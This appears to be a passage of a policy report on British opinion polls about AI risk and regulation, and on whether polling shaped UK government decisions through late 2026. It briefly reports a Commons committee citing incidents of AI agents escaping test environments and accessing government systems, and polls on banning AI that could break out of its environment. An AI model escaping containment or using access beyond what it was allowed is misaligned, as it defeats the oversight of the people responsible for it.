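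In a separate YouGov study, 68% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Sunak's assurance that the government was dealing with the issue probably matched what most people wanted, but many would have doubted that it could do so effectively.

### The dispute around the AI Safety Summit

In the week of the November 2023 summit, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, warned Sunak not to lose sight of the "here and now" threats to people's jobs. YouGov reported this warning alongside its finding that 18% of respondents thought first of humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday effects. There is no sign that the TUC relied on the poll.

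One reading of the result, which supports the TUC, is that extinction was not a priority for most people and that a government concentrating on it risked neglecting what they worried about. Another is that people can take a risk seriously even if it isn't the first one they think of, just as most people want seat belts though few think first of fatal crashes when they think about cars.

The contingency-plan result favours the second reading. In May 2023, 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, and shortly afterwards 64% wanted contingency plans. Even if all of the 17% wanted plans, another 47% of the public wanted them while thinking first of something else. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and "threats from robots and AI" need not mean extinction. The result also does little to weaken the TUC's case, since ministers have limited time and what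 people think of first may be a fair guide to how they want ministers to spend it.

Only 14% of people had confidence in current and future UK governments to regulate AI well, with little difference between Conservative voters (17%) and Labour voters (13%). Even among people optimistic about AI's impact, 58% lacked confidence in governments' ability to regulate it. Just 18% of people thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly.

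### ControlAI's polls on superintelligence

A week before the AI Safety Summit, the campaign group ControlAI published a poll it had commissioned from YouGov. Of those surveyed on 18–19 October 2023, 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly gaining superhuman abilities. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) described the results as a "broad, demographically and politically diverse mandate" for regulation.

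ControlAI pointed out that people had backed every regulation in the poll, including technical ones. For example, 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models), 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. ControlAI took the low share of "don't know" answers as a good sign. A sceptic could take it as a bad sign, because about half of Britons told YouGov around that time that they had little or no understanding of AI. Some of those who agreed must therefore have been approving something they barely understood. Survey respondents also tend to agree with a pollster's proposals, particularly ones that sound like safety measures.

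One-sided wording can't fully explain these majorities, because people distinguished between proposals. Only 5% opposed a ban on deepfakes, while 24% opposed slowing the growth of AI's capabilities and 57% supported it. An American experiment in April 2023 also suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation, since support for a pause barely changed when people read arguments for and against it. Calling these majorities a "mandate" still goes too far, because people can support a ban in a survey without caring enough about it to change their vote, or without having considered what they would give up.

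ControlAI commissioned another YouGov survey, which polled 2,344 UK adults on 16–17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. It also reports that support for prohibition was 60% for AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% for AI that could recursively self-improve (repeatedly make itself more capable), and 75% for AI that could break out of its environment. These are ControlAI's paraphrases, and the exact questions are unconfirmed.

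The wording matters most for the 73%, because "halting the quick development" of superintelligence could mean either stopping it or only slowing it. The lower support for prohibition suggests that some people wanted only to slow it. The 2023 figures were 74% and 60%, so if the questions were similar, opinion had hardly moved in 15 months.

BGR, a technology news site, reported that a statement by 16 British lawmakers from both major parties accompanied the poll results and called for regulation of superintelligence. This is the clearest case found of politicians and a YouGov poll on advanced AI appearing in the same campaign. Labour had promised tougher AI laws before winning the 2024 election, but by the time of the poll the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was promoting AI as a source of economic growth.

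ControlAI also worked directly with members of the House of Lords. In a debate on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked the group for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He began by citing a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and also thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether either debate included a poll figure.

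### Distrust as an argument for adoption and for regulation

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, treated public unease as an obstacle. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) used an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults from May and June 2025, rather than YouGov's polling. In that survey, 39% saw AI more as a risk to the economy and 20% more as an opportunity. Lack of trust in AI content was the most common barrier to using AI, cited by 38%. They argued that the government would struggle to carry out its AI plans without broad public support.

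In the paper, Gilbert and Zandermann want the government to show people useful applications of AI, test whether AI services work for the public, and fill gaps in regulation. But they worry that misinformed attitudes could produce needlessly restrictive laws, and they compare this with Germany's decision to close its nuclear power plants after Fukushima. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence would think ministers should obey a public demand for restriction rather than treat it as a problem to manage.

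Part of the case for trust rests on a correlation between using AI and worrying less about it. Among people who used AI every week, 26% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Gilbert and Zandermann describe a spiral in which trust and use reinforce each other. That is plausible, but people who already liked AI would also be more likely to use it, so getting a reluctant person to try a chatbot might not change their mind.

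Later results suggest that worry slows adoption less than the argument implies. In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week and that their concerns, especially about privacy and trust, did not appear to stop regular use. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, nearly half had not used generative AI in the past year. The surveys are not directly comparable, but use seems to have grown quickly while the public remained uneasy. It might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more.

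A December 2025 survey supplied a more openly political argument. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights used YouGov data from 2,911 UK adults for *What the UK public thinks about AI*. They found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Yet 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. They also had people rate campaign messages from moment to moment, and found that the best ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done.

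The report claims that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". People who had voted Labour in 2024 and since left the party were more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. This doesn't show that they left because of AI. Someone who has lost faith in a government over the cost of living will probably also doubt that it can protect them from AI. The report acknowledges that AI is not the only cause, and a survey taken at one time can't establish how much it contributed.

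The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) argued that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and that trust required legal safeguards. As evidence that trust had suffered, its summary cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and accessed government systems, rather than survey results.

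### Whether polls changed any decision

We found no evidence that a poll changed a government decision on AI. The autumn 2026 debate is the best test of this, because the government changed its position within three months and ministers explained why.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and operation of artificial superintelligence. Two days later, YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. The next day, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, and ControlAI published their letter. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and described superintelligence as a security threat. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. By then ControlAI had been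 publicising majority support for a ban for almost three years.

Parliament was also still discussing the "here and now" harms that the TUC had raised in 2023. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, mainly because of discrimination, loss of privacy and difficulty getting redress. Not all supporters of new AI laws, then, feared extinction, and poll majorities for "regulation" may reflect the same mix of motives.

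The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long-term inquiry. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) linked the launch to whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials.

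Burnham went further on 30 November, telling senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes his explanation for the change. The AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI, had warned in a letter that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Burnham had also spoken to other leaders and to the heads of AI companies, some of whom thought governments needed to intervene. More AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

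*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. It mentions no opinion poll. Two days later, Narayan suggested he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction from the*).

The institute's letter and the cyberattacks are better-supported explanations for the announcement than polling, because Burnham named them and they came just before it. Polling could still have had an influence, since politicians do not always admit to following it, and ministers may have found it easier to act because they knew the public would approve. But the commissioned polls had found similar majorities in 2023 and 2025, when the government was not willing to go as far, so those majorities alone can't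 explain the timing. Public worry may have grown by September 2026, as YouGov's headline that month indicated, and that could have added to the pressure.
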